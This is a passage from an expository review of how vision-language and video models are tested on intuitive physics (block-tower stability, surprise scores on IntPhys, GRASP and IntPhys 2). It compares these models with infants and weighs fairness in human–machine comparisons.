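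The models also failed to apply what they had learned to a closely related question. They saw a pyramid of blocks and had to say whether any others would fall if the red one were removed. The smallest pyramid has two blocks side by side and a third across them. The red block is never at the top, so removing it from this pyramid leaves a two-block tower for the model to judge. Yet models trained on one task did not do well on the other. Models trained on 5,000 pictures from each task did well on both, so they had the capacity for both.

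The researchers had expected training on pyramids to help with towers, since a model has to judge stability to know what would fall. But a model might instead learn the answers for pyramids from a pattern that doesn't apply to towers, such as where the red block usually is when others fall.

The researchers also collected one human judgment for each of the 10,000 pictures of short towers, and only 63.5% were correct. A model trained on these judgments still learned to predict which towers really fell, and it surprisingly did better on the photographs than a model trained on the correct answers.

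Training on people's answers also made the model agree more with people. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for how often two judges would agree just because both are accurate. Two judges who are each right on 70% of towers will agree on 58% of them if their mistakes are unrelated, because both are right on 49% and both wrong on 9%. Kappa is then 0. It is 1 if they always agree, and 0.5 if they agree on 79% of towers, halfway between 58% and 100%. Training raised the model's kappa with people from 0.17 to 0.35 on simulated towers and from 0.10 to 0.31 on photographs, but kappa stayed around zero on pyramids.

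A possible reason is that a model trained on correct answers can learn to use tiny details of the simulated pictures that people do not notice and that photographs lack. A model trained on people's answers would benefit only from using cues that people can see, which would be more likely to appear in photographs too.

### Learning to build by trial and error

Toddlers learn about blocks partly by stacking them and seeing what happens. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, by the same group, tested whether models also learn from building towers. It used Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model with 8 billion parameters, and simulated towers of up to four cubes. In one set of pictures, only the top cube was out of line, too far to the left or right. In the other, a spare cube lay on the floor beside an aligned tower.

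The researchers trained separate copies of the model on four tasks. In the first, the model labeled a tower with a misplaced top cube as stable or unstable. In the second, it output the distance to move that cube sideways. In the other two, the cube was on the floor, and the model output only the sideways distance in one task and both the sideways and upward distances in the other.

For each task, one copy of the model learned from 10,000 pictures with the right answers, and another learned by trial and error from 10,000 pictures. The second copy produced 16 answers for each picture and received a reward for each answer. Training then made the answers with rewards above the average for that picture more likely. If there were only four answers, with rewards of 19, 12, −1 and −2, the average would be 7, and the model would become more likely to give the first two.

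In the building tasks, an answer that produced a stable tower earned 20 × e^(−d²) points, where d was the cube's distance from the best position. A perfect placement earned 20 points, and one at a distance of 0.5 earned 15.6. An answer that left the tower unstable received a negative score. If the program could not read the answer, the model lost 5 points.

Both methods taught the models to do well on the tasks they were trained on. When judging stability in new pictures, the model trained by trial and error was right 94.3% of the time, and the one trained on examples 96.9%. In the two tasks that needed only a sideways distance, models trained by either method scored nearly the full 20 points. When the task needed two distances, the model trained on examples scored 19.9 points and the one trained by trial and error scored 17.3.

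However, the stability task is much easier than judging an ordinary tower. Only the top cube is out of line, so the task is physically the same as judging one box on a platform. A score of 97% therefore does not show that the model can judge a staircase of blocks or a stack with a counterweight.

The next table shows the percentage of stability judgments each copy got right on the simulated towers and on 100 of Lerer's photographs. It leaves out unreadable answers.

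| Task in training | Simulated, trial and error | Simulated, examples | Photographs, trial and error | Photographs, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge stability | 94.3 | 96.9 | 60 | 59 |
| Move the top cube sideways | 78.8 | 62.4 | 57 | 53 |
| Move the floor cube sideways | 50.3 | 59.6 | 52 | 55 |
| Move the floor cube sideways and up | 74.0 | 50.6 | 31 | 57 |

Even the copies trained to judge stability scored only about 60% on the photographs. The researchers note that this is below the human average of 65.6%, but with 100 photographs it is hard to distinguish from either that average or guessing.

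Groth's much simpler network had scored higher on Lerer's photographs, at 74.7%. It had learned from varied pictures in which the instability could occur at any level of the stack, whereas the 2026 study used a fixed camera and block size and misplaced only the top cube. The narrow training data may explain the poor transfer better than any general weakness of vision-language models.

### Did building help?

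The best evidence that building teaches a model something about stability comes from the copy that learned by trial and error to move the top cube to a better position. When it then judged whether towers would stand, it scored 78.8% (see table), while the copy that learned the building task from examples scored only 62.4%.

The paper's main text gives 62.4% for both copies, which would mean trial and error had no advantage here. But the main table and appendix give 78.8% for trial and error, so the figure in the text is probably a copying mistake.

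Learning by trial and error did not consistently improve stability judgments. In a version of the experiment that used a 32-billion-parameter model, the copy that learned from examples got somewhat better at judging stability, but the copies that learned by trial and error did not. Qwen3-VL-8B was also better than chance at the stability task before any of this training, so its 78.8% score did not come entirely from what it learned by moving cubes.

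Many scores on the other combinations of tasks are average rewards, not accuracies, so they are easy to misread. The copy that learned by trial and error to move a cube sideways and up scored −0.264 on stability. In that task, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one earned nothing and an unreadable one lost 1 point. The program could not read 5,770 of the 10,000 answers, and the penalties for these made the score negative. Of the answers it could read, 74% were correct, although these may have been for easier towers.

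The same copy was right on 31% of the photographs. That is far worse than guessing, so unreadable answers may have lowered this figure too, even though the paper lists it among results for readable answers only.

Another copy of the model learned from examples to give one number for the cube on the floor. When the task required two numbers, it scored exactly −5, the penalty for an unreadable answer. It evidently never answered in the right form, so the score doesn't show whether it could work out where the cube should go.

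The copies trained to judge stability earned 10.6 and 12.2 points out of 20 when they had to move the top cube, but this does not mean that they placed half the cubes well. A model that left every cube where it was would earn points for each tower that was already stable.

Some of the failures are striking even allowing for these problems. Copies that had learned to slide the top cube into place almost perfectly scored slightly below zero when sliding a cube from the floor. Both tasks require one number, the sideways distance, and differ mainly in that the cube on the floor has further to go. A model that had learned how distances in the picture correspond to numbers should have been able to do both.

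The researchers found one sign of hidden progress in an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Copies that had learned to move the top cube showed no immediate skill at judging stability, but they learned it faster than the original model when trained on it. After 100 steps, the copies that had first learned from examples scored 78% to 84%, while the original model scored lower. The original model was giving readable answers by then, so the copies' advantage did not come only from practice with the answer format.

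This experiment is a weak test of the idea that people learn physics through play. In the main version, the model output a number and received a score but never saw the tower stand or fall. The researchers also tried a version with three pictures, in which the model was shown the results of two earlier moves. But the model had not chosen those moves, so it could not use them to test ideas of its own. It learned this version well but still could not do the version with one picture.

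### What can a probe find inside the model?

The model's internal activity contained enough information to tell stable towers from unstable ones before the researchers trained it on towers. They found this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from the numbers in one layer of a network. Probes trained and tested on 600 pictures predicted stability much more accurately than the model's own answers did. Training the model on towers barely changed the probes' results. Other probes could predict how far the top cube was out of line, even in the original model.

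The researchers suggest that the model has the ability to judge these towers but does not use it when tested. Their own explanation of the probes' success gives a reason to doubt this generous reading. The camera and the size of the cubes never change, so a cube shifted by a given distance always covers the same columns of the picture. A classifier can therefore tell whether the tower is stable by checking if a few pixels along the picture's horizontal centre line show a cube or the background.

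If so, the probe needs only the location of something coloured in the picture, which almost any system that processes images will preserve. The probe was also trained on labelled towers, so the probe, rather than the model, may have supplied the link between the cube's position and the tower's stability. Conwell's classifier raised the same problem, because it could judge towers using the features of a network trained only to recognise objects.

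If the same kind of probe did equally well when trained directly on the pictures' pixels, the original result would show little about what the model has learned. A harder test would vary the camera and misplace blocks at several levels, so that no small set of pixels gave the answer. If a probe trained on some heights also worked on others, the model would more plausibly contain something like a general representation of stability.

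Still, the model differed from people in failing to use the information. A person who can see that the top cube hangs mostly over the edge will usually say it will fall, while the model's answers depended on which task and answer format it had been trained on.

### Describing the tower before judging it

Another approach leaves the large model unchanged and gives it a written description of the tower. In *Physics Context Builders*, Balazadeh, Ataei and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to write these descriptions, then gave them to a larger model, such as GPT-4o, along with the picture and the question. They wanted to separate seeing from reasoning, since a good description should help a model that can reason about the physics but misreads the picture.

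Researchers tested vision-language models on Falling Tower, a collection of 4,864 simulated pictures of stacked objects with about 73,000 questions and answers. Some questions ask what is in the picture, and others ask whether an object or the whole tower will stay still. A physics program provides the answers.

Without descriptions, the large models perceived the towers well but judged their stability poorly. GPT-4o counted the objects correctly in 99.3% of cases but judged stability correctly in only 59.6%. The table shows the percentage of correct stability judgments with and without the descriptions.

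| Model | Simulated, alone | Simulated, with description | Photographs, alone | Photographs, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.6 | 85.1 | 55.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.1 | 84.7 | 36.8 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.5 | 84.9 | 60.0 | 57.9 |

The models' scores without descriptions may be even less impressive than they look. PaliGemma, the small model that the researchers trained, scored 39.1% on tower stability both before and after training on questions about what was in the picture. Its score on the stability of single objects did not change either, so it was probably giving the same answer every time. If that answer was right for 39.1% of the towers, always giving the opposite answer would score 60.9%, which is higher than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro scored.

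The descriptions clearly helped the three large models judge simulated towers, but the models may have been relying on a judgment that the small model had already made, and adding little reasoning of their own. Their scores had differed by more than seven points before they were given descriptions, which brought all three to about 85%. PaliGemma, the small model, scored 87.6% when the researchers trained it to answer the questions directly. It learned to write descriptions from the physics program's records, which also supplied the correct answers.

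To find out how much the large models contribute, researchers could limit the descriptions to the objects' positions and sizes. The descriptions would then be of little help unless the model knew the stability rule, which it could use to calculate the answer.

Balazadeh and colleagues describe the transfer to real objects as successful, but they used only 20 photographs of 3D-printed shapes. GPT-4o's improvement from 55% to 70% is three more correct answers, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with the descriptions. Guessing would get at least 14 out of 20 right about 6% of the time, so even the best of these scores is weak evidence.

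### What about the newest models?

These scores can't be used to estimate how well Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 would do, because GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are several generations old and the models in the training studies are far smaller than today's leading ones. Researchers who tested physical reasoning in 2026 often used scenes other than block towers, such as the rows of dominoes in *DominoBench* (2026).

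*ViSTR-Bench* (2026) includes Jenga towers, which models see in a series of frames from a film. One model's reasoning shows how much can depend on reading the picture correctly. A hand was pointing at the middle block of a layer near the bottom of the tower. The model first counted three blocks in that layer, so removing the middle one would leave a block on each side to hold the tower up. It then corrected its count to two, the middle block and one at the far right, and concluded that the tower would topple to the left because its centre of mass was over the block about to be removed. The physics is sound, but with the first count it would have led to the conclusion that the tower would stay up.

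In another response to the same kind of question, the model treated the fact that the tower was still standing in all 16 frames as a sign that it would stay up. That does not follow, since the hand might not have removed the block yet.

The closest evidence about the newest models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google test of 544 questions that people find easy. Sixteen questions cover everyday physics, such as gravity, and another 68 cover how objects are arranged in space, including stacking. The paper does not describe any question about whether a tower will fall.

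Across the whole test, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try, Gemini 4 Carbon 95.6% and Claude Fable 5.2 93.4%. People averaged 90.8%, though they answered only one version of each question. The researchers had kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, so the newest models would probably do better on an unfiltered set.

Kelly and colleagues also used a much stricter measure. They grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and calculated how often a model would answer all four correctly on each of four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers. On the sets about space and position, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 90.1% of the time, Claude Fable 5.2 74.3% and Gemini 4 Carbon 73.1%. There were only 27 such sets, so the differences between these models are uncertain.

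About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading a picture, most often by misjudging a position, direction or path. Such mistakes would matter when judging a tower close to tipping over. Giving the models more time to reason hardly helped them count objects, but it raised their strict scores by about 13 points on spatial reasoning and 14 on everyday physics.

Small changes to a question could also still cause errors. In one set of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant had 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three together had 11. A tower test that showed these models a single picture of each tower could easily miss this kind of weakness.

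## Can a machine be tested for surprise, as an infant is?

Researchers can test an AI model much as psychologists test infants, by showing it a possible and an impossible event and comparing its responses. Instead of looking time, they use a surprise score, which measures how far the model's prediction was from what the film then showed. If a model has learned that unsupported objects fall, a film of a box that stays in midair should score higher than one of a box that drops. V-JEPA, a network from Meta, almost always gives the impossible film the higher score when the films are simple, but it does little better than guessing on harder films about hidden objects. Even a correct result can mislead, because an impossible film may be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to physics.

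### How researchers score a film

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested the neural network V-JEPA with a procedure that later studies have adapted. V-JEPA's two main parts are an encoder, which turns video into a long list of numbers called a representation, and a predictor, which estimates the representation of parts of the video it does not receive. In training, the researchers hide large blocks of ordinary videos, and the network learns to predict the representation of the hidden parts. Because it does not have to predict every pixel, it can ignore unpredictable details.

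In the test, the network receives the first few frames of a short clip, usually 16 frames long, and predicts the representation of the rest. The researchers encode the real frames and measure how far off the prediction was. If the network predicted 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 and the real numbers were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the errors would be 0.1, 0.4 and 0, for a total of 0.5. The researchers repeat this with clips that start two frames apart throughout the film, and average the results. The network gets no training in telling possible films from impossible ones.

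Suppose a film yields five clips. In the possible version, a box slides off a platform and falls, and the model's errors are 0.50, 0.52, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.50, an average of 0.51. The impossible version is the same until the box leaves the platform and stays in midair. The errors are then 0.50, 0.52, 0.51, 0.62 and 0.55, an average of 0.54. The model gets this pair right because its average error is 0.03 higher for the impossible film. Its accuracy is the percentage of pairs it gets right, and guessing would give 50%.

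Ranking two matched films is easier than judging one film alone, because some scenes are hard to predict whatever happens in them. A second pair, set in a busier room, might have averages of 0.60 for the possible film and 0.62 for the impossible one. The model would rank both pairs correctly, but no single cutoff would separate the possible films from the impossible ones, because the possible film in the busy room scores higher than the impossible film in the quiet one.

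V-JEPA's real scores have the same problem. In one set of 60 pairs about whether hidden objects continue to exist, the impossible films scored only 0.0078 higher on average than their partners. Scores varied more than that from film to film, with standard deviations of about 0.012 for impossible films and 0.016 for possible ones. If all these numbers followed bell curves, the best cutoff would sort about 61% of single films correctly, while comparing partners would identify the impossible film in about 89% of pairs. V-JEPA's actual accuracy on the pairs was higher than this estimate.

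For single films, Garrido and colleagues got better results from the highest error in the film than from the average. An impossible event may last only a moment, so averaging dilutes it. Using the highest error increased the gap between possible and impossible films in that set to about 0.03. But a high error does not always mean something impossible has happened. An object that enters from outside the picture also makes the error jump, because it is hard to predict.

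### Few of the tests involve falling

The earliest of these tests were about hidden objects. Riochet and colleagues, including Lerer and Fergus from the block-tower study, released IntPhys in 2018. In its impossible films, simulated objects vanish, change shape or jump from one place to another, often behind a screen. IntPhys does not test support or gravity.

Smith and colleagues followed in 2019 with ADEPT, a model that represents a scene as a set of objects with approximate shapes, predicts how they will move and compares its predictions with what appears. They checked its surprise against people's judgments of the same events. In 2022 Piloto and colleagues introduced PLATO, which learns from films how objects move but needs outlines that mark each object. They tested it with Physical Concepts, a set of films covering five principles, including continuity and solidity. Neither project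 tested support or gravity.

Weihs, Baillargeon and colleagues published InfLevel in 2022. It uses films of real objects to test gravity, solidity and whether objects continue to exist. Before the gravity films, the viewer must see a clip that introduces the objects, because without it nobody could tell which outcome is possible.

GRASP, which Jassim and colleagues first described in 2023, uses simulated films to test support and gravity. In the support test, an object is pushed off a platform and either lands on the ground or hangs in the air. In the gravity test, a ball either drops to the floor or stops on the way down.

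None of these tests varies how much of a box rests on its platform, and none uses lopsided boxes or towers. GRASP's support films require only the expectation that an object with nothing under it will fall, which infants seem to have at 3 months. A perfect score would therefore match the first step in Baillargeon's sequence and provide no evidence about the later ones.

### What V-JEPA gets right

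V-JEPA's main version ranked 98% of the IntPhys pairs correctly, 66% of the GRASP pairs and 62% of the InfLevel pairs. Garrido and colleagues tested individual principles with five copies of a smaller version. The copies averaged 98.1% on GRASP's support films, the best result on any principle in the three tests.

The researchers also tested 20 untrained networks with random settings. These networks have learned no physics, so they should score 50% unless the films differ in some other way that affects their errors. On GRASP's support films, they averaged 58.4%, and individual scores varied widely. Something in the pictures must therefore favour the right answer slightly, but not nearly enough to account for 98.1%.

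V-JEPA did less well on gravity. It averaged 74.9% on GRASP's gravity films, compared with 55.3% for untrained networks. Garrido and colleagues counted films that test both gravity and support under both headings, so V-JEPA's accuracy on the other gravity films was probably lower. On InfLevel's gravity films, it did not reliably beat untrained networks. That result is poor evidence about whether V-JEPA predicts that things will fall, because the model processes only a few seconds of film at a time and so could not use the earlier clip that introduced the objects.

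For most results, Garrido and colleagues also set the number of frames the network saw before predicting to whatever worked best for each principle. They acknowledge that infants get no such help, since nobody tells them which principle is being tested. Using a fixed number of frames lowered V-JEPA's scores only slightly.

They conclude that a system can learn intuitive physics without built-in core knowledge. A version trained on only 128 hours of unique video ranked more than 70% of the IntPhys pairs correctly for every principle. But every version processed the equivalent of about 30 years of video in training, so this one went through its 128 hours roughly 2,000 times. The result is good evidence that a network can learn to rank these films without built-in knowledge of objects, but it cannot show whether infants have such knowledge. V-JEPA did not reliably beat untrained networks on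 solidity, one of the principles that Spelke thinks are innate.

The 98% on IntPhys may also be too high. Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, report that the original films contain a shortcut in the way they were rendered. They rebuilt the test without it, and the best models they tried, including V-JEPA's successor, V-JEPA 2, scored only about 71%. Untrained networks score about 51% on the original films, so a network apparently has to learn something before it can use the shortcut. The support films come from GRASP, so this flaw does not affect them.

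### Harder films, near-chance scores

After V-JEPA came close to a perfect score on the original test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of 1,416 films that are more realistic. The new films test whether a model can detect violations of four principles: objects continue to exist, keep their appearance, move along continuous paths and do not pass through one another. They do not test support or gravity. In many of them the camera moves, so an object can go out of view because the camera has turned away.

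As in the original IntPhys, each scene comes as a set of four films, which prevents some shortcuts. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in the way, and either swerves or rolls straight on. The ball cannot roll straight on if the brick is there, and has no reason to swerve if it isn't. A model whose prediction error rises whenever the ball swerves would be right about the pair without the brick but wrong about the pair with it, and would score 50% overall.

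The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The held-out set consists of films whose answers the researchers have not published. A dash means Bordes and colleagues list no score.

| Model or judge | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
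| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

On the original IntPhys, Garrido and colleagues found that V-JEPA matched or beat people on every principle. On IntPhys 2 people did far better, and the gap between them and the first four models is even wider than it looks, because those models only had to rank the two films in a pair, whereas people judged films one at a time. After watching ten physically possible films to get used to the simulation, three people rated each film's plausibility from 1 to 4, and the majority decided the answer. The predictive models did no better than chance when Bordes and colleagues made them judge single films.

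V-JEPA 2's 57.5% is also the best of several runs with different settings. Its 56.4% on the held-out set is more trustworthy, because the researchers fixed the settings beforehand. But that set has only 172 pairs, and random guessing would score at least that high about 5% of the time.

Cosmos-4B's score of 85.4% on IntPhys complicates one of Garrido and colleagues' conclusions. They found that VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did little better than untrained networks, and argued that predicting representations was the key to V-JEPA's success. But Bordes and colleagues class Cosmos-4B, a video generator, as a pixel predictor too. Either pixel prediction can work, or Cosmos-4B benefited from the shortcut that Villar-Corrales and colleagues later removed.

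The low scores on IntPhys 2 may be due more to weak memory than to weak understanding of physics. Objects stay hidden for longer than in earlier tests, and a model that retains no information about an object cannot register its disappearance as surprising. The scenes are also more varied and detailed. The results do not contradict V-JEPA's success with GRASP's support films, where the object stays in view.

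### Asking a model about the film

Vision-language models do not usually predict the next frames, so researchers have to ask them which events are possible. For its gravity films, GRASP asks the model whether the ball's path is plausible, given how objects behave on Earth. The model has to answer yes or no for each film separately, which is the harder version of the task.

In *Pixels to Principles*, Ballout, Jassim and Bruni (2025) tested nine open models from three families, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, on GRASP's videos. No model scored above about 54% overall, compared with about 80% for people. But the largest version of InternVL 2.5 scored about 97.7% on the scene that tests support when it was first asked to describe the video.

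Ballout and colleagues tried so many combinations of model, scene and question that some would score high by luck, but 97.7% on 256 films is far too high to be luck. The model may have done well because support violations are unusually easy to see. It received only one frame per second, so it could miss the moment when two balls collide, but an object hanging in the air would still be there in the next frame. V-JEPA, which works very differently, also did best on support, which suggests that these films are easy rather than that either model understands support especially well.

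How researchers ask a question can matter as much as the model. When Ballout and colleagues asked the largest Qwen 2.5 VL model which way a ball was rolling, it was right 52.5% of the time when it wrote its answer freely, and 99.4% of the time when they compared the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. A wrong answer about physics could likewise come from the way the model had to respond.

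Ballout and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the models' internal activity to separate possible from impossible GRASP films. Classifiers using the image-processing part of a model were up to 85% accurate, and in all nine models they did better than classifiers using the language part. The researchers conclude that the models detect the relevant differences but fail to use them when they answer. However, they trained the classifiers on 80% of the films and tested them on new films from the same 16 scenes, so the classifiers could have learned what an impossible film looks like in each scene. On IntPhys 2, where the scenes vary much more, the same kind of classifier did no better than chance.

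Villar-Corrales and colleagues tested a newer model, Gemini-4 Argon, on IntPhys-X, which combines sight and sound. For example, a model might hear two or three drum strikes and have to choose the matching film. Gemini-4 Argon averaged 65.3% on the simpler tasks, and people averaged about 95%. In the hardest task, the model had to work out from sounds alone how someone had moved three cups and where the ball under one of them ended up. No model beat chance on this task, while people scored 84%. None of the tasks involves one object supporting another.

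Part of this gap arises because some models receive only a small share of each film's frames. On simulated films, people matched sounds to events correctly 95% of the time at 30 frames per second, but only 72% at two. Some of the language models received between 1.6 and 5 frames per second.

### Would it help to see what a child sees?

V-JEPA learned from online videos, such as cooking tutorials, which look very different from what an infant sees. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) instead trained a V-JEPA network on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from head cameras that three children wore for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months.

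The network scored 50% on IntPhys 2, the same as guessing. A different type of network trained on SAYCam scored 53%, and a V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of online tutorials scored 54%. V-JEPA 2, trained on more than a million hours of video, scored 52%. Su and colleagues conclude in their opinion paper that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough. They suggest that a model also needs information about its own movements and actions, as a child has when reaching for something or turning to look.

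The experiment is a weak test of that idea, because every network scored close to 50%. The V-JEPA network that scored 54% had correctly ranked more than 70% of the pairs for every principle in the original IntPhys. IntPhys 2 was therefore too hard to reveal differences that an easier test can detect. If the SAYCam network had learned something simple, such as that unsupported things fall, this test would not have shown it.

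The SAYCam network also had very little training. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, calculated from the network's stored records that it had processed about 467,000 short clips. These amount to roughly 260 hours of video, less than one full pass through SAYCam. V-JEPA's main version had processed about 276 million clips, almost 600 times as many.

Xu and Cai trained a similar network for longer on BabyView, a collection of video from head cameras worn by children aged 6 to 36 months. The network processed about 1,500 hours of video in total. Its accuracy rose from about 50% to the mid-50s on IntPhys but stayed near 50% on Physical Concepts. These results count somewhat against the idea that a child's view makes physics easy to learn, but the network was smaller than V-JEPA's main version and still had only about a hundredth as much training.

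Neither collection includes the first six months of life, and by six months infants already look longer at a box that floats. Su and colleagues acknowledge that SAYCam is much smaller than what a child sees and leaves out much of a child's experience. Their suggestion about action fits the fact that infants begin to consider how much of a box is supported soon after they learn to sit up. But Baillargeon's 11-month-olds learned about lopsided boxes just by watching, so vision was enough for them to learn at least that rule, given that they already knew a good deal about objects.

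### Is a high surprise score like a long look?

A surprise score avoids some problems with looking time. A model does not get tired, bored or curious, and its settings do not change during the test, so it gives the same film the same score every time. The score also measures prediction directly, whereas an infant may look longer because it worked out only afterwards that something was wrong.

But critics' objection to the infant studies also applies to surprise scores, since a model may be responding to how the display looks. Its error can rise because more of the picture has changed or because the change is unfamiliar. Matching the two films helps only until they diverge, after which they show different things in different places.

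In tests of support, this problem may work against the model. The box falls in the possible film and stays still in the impossible one. Movement is usually harder to predict than stillness, so a model with no knowledge of gravity might give the possible film the higher score. Xu and Cai found a pair of IntPhys films in which three networks made larger errors on the possible film, in exactly the area where the two films differed. They suspect this was because an object moved only in the possible film, but they have not tested that explanation. Völter and Huber's dogs also reacted more to a ball that fell than to one that stayed up. If GRASP's films have the same bias, V-JEPA's 98.1% on support is more impressive, because the network achieved it despite that bias.

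Xu and Cai also checked whether a network's errors occur where and when the violation happens. They marked the parts of each film where the possible and impossible versions differ, and compared the score for those parts with the usual score for the whole picture. In one pair, the impossible film scored 0.0691 higher in the marked area but 0.0169 lower over the whole picture, so the usual method counted a correct response as a mistake. In another pair, the impossible film scored 0.0318 lower in the marked area but slightly higher overall, so the usual method counted the pair as correct even though the higher score came from outside the marked area.

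For a BabyView network early in training, the two methods disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs from Physical Concepts. This disagreement is less concerning because the network scored only 44% by one method and 47% by the other, and two ways of scoring a network that cannot do the task will often give different results.

The results for continuity are more worrying, because which network does better depends on which errors are counted. By the usual method, Su's SAYCam network ranked about 80% of the continuity pairs in Physical Concepts correctly, compared with 68% for V-JEPA's much larger main version. When Xu and Cai counted only errors in the marked areas, the SAYCam network fell to 54% and the larger one rose to 73%. This local score is also imperfect, because the network's representation of each part of the picture draws on the rest, so a violation in one place can cause errors in another.

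Researchers can also separate physics from appearance by changing the picture without breaking a physical rule. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a test in which an object either changes colour abruptly or jumps to a random place. The model's surprise was consistently higher for frames with a jump than for the same frames without one. A jump also changes many pixels, so comparing it with the colour change is more informative. The colour change is still an imperfect control, because GRASP and IntPhys 2 both count a sudden change of colour as impossible.

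To test whether a model has learned that objects need support, researchers could adapt the control that Needham and Baillargeon used with infants, in which a hand kept hold of the box in midair. A film for the model would show the box leave the platform and stay up because a hand or a string visibly held it. If the surprise score rose as much as it did for a box that floated by itself, the model would be responding to the box's unusual position rather than its lack of support. Comparing V-JEPA with untrained networks cannot distinguish these explanations, because a network could learn from ordinary videos that objects are rarely seen in midair without learning that they need support.

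## When is a comparison between infants, animals and machines fair?

An infant and a neural network may respond differently to a floating box because they know different things about falling, or because researchers tested them in different ways. A fair comparison must distinguish between these explanations. Psychologists have long had this problem when comparing infants with adults, or apes with people. They separate competence, which is what a subject knows, from performance, which is what it does in a particular test.

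Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines should distinguish what a system knows (its competence) from what it does (its performance). The distinction comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows the past tense of "swim". An English speaker who cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin usually doesn't know the language.

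In one of Firestone's examples, babies at home drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry about what gravity will do to them. They may just have poor control of their hands, so this behaviour does not show that they don't expect things to fall. In Needham and Baillargeon's experiment on support, infants did not have to use their hands, and they looked longer at the floating box.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers do not learn to speak, but this could be because their vocal tracts cannot make the sounds. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for grammar.

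### Three ways to match the conditions

Firestone describes three ways to make a comparison fairer, each with an example from research on how networks classify pictures. One is to give machines human limits. Changes too small for people to notice can make a network misclassify a picture. People see the picture on a screen and through imperfect eyes, so the changes may never reach their minds, and the network's mistake may not show that networks and people process pictures very differently. Elsayed and colleagues looked for changes that would still fool networks after the picture had passed through a model of the human retina. To make these networks classify a cat as a dog, they had to add doglike features, and people who saw the picture briefly also took it for a dog.

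Researchers can also test people under a machine's limits. Some networks confidently label a meaningless pattern as an object, such as a crossword puzzle, but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from a few of the same labels, people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes this result, though its reviewers noted that agreement was still above chance in its re-analyses.

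Sometimes the fairest test uses different materials for each subject. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a picture, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks below a critical size. Networks' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches, but researchers had chosen those patches to suit people. When Funke and colleagues chose patches to suit a network, its accuracy also dropped sharply.

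Some differences remain even when the comparison is fair. In 2018 Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks to tell whether two shapes were the same or different. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. Because the pictures were simple and there were only two possible answers, Firestone concludes that the difference is probably deep, at least for networks of this kind.

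Tower research already has some counterparts to these methods. Conwell and colleagues showed people each tower for only a quarter of a second, which gave them little more information than a network gets from a single picture. Nobody seems to have tried the reverse, shifting the blocks in a network's pictures to match human error, which Battaglia and colleagues estimated at about 20% of a block's shorter side. If the network then predicted that too many towers would fall, as people do, it would seem that Zhang's networks lack this bias because they locate blocks more precisely than people do.

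### Judging too generously and too harshly

A test result can mislead whether the test-taker passes or fails. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of two students, one who passes an exam by cheating and one who knows the material but fails from anxiety. Psychologists look for both kinds of error when they test people, but the paper argues that researchers testing language models almost always look only for undeserved success.

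Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the bias of scoring animals or machines against an inflated picture of human ability. This mistake is easy to make with block towers because people are worse at judging them than we tend to assume. They misjudged about a third of Lerer's photographs and most of the stable piles in Zhang's four-block test. A model that scores 60% on the photographs is therefore close to human accuracy, and would seem to do badly only if we assumed that adults are always right.

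The human average can also vary. *H-ARC* (2024), which measured how well people solve a set of visual puzzles called ARC, warns that its averages might change with different pay, more time pressure or a broader group of people. Conwell's participants did far better on two-block towers than Schulze Buschoff's, so whether a model reaches "human level" could depend on which study the human score comes from.

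The opposite mistake is to credit a machine with a human ability too quickly. Frank (2023), in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, recommends methods from developmental psychology, because its researchers have long had to work out what lies behind the behaviour of subjects who cannot explain themselves. Melanie Mitchell took up this idea in a 2025 NeurIPS talk. The written version, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, sets out six principles, and she considers the use of control experiments perhaps the most important.

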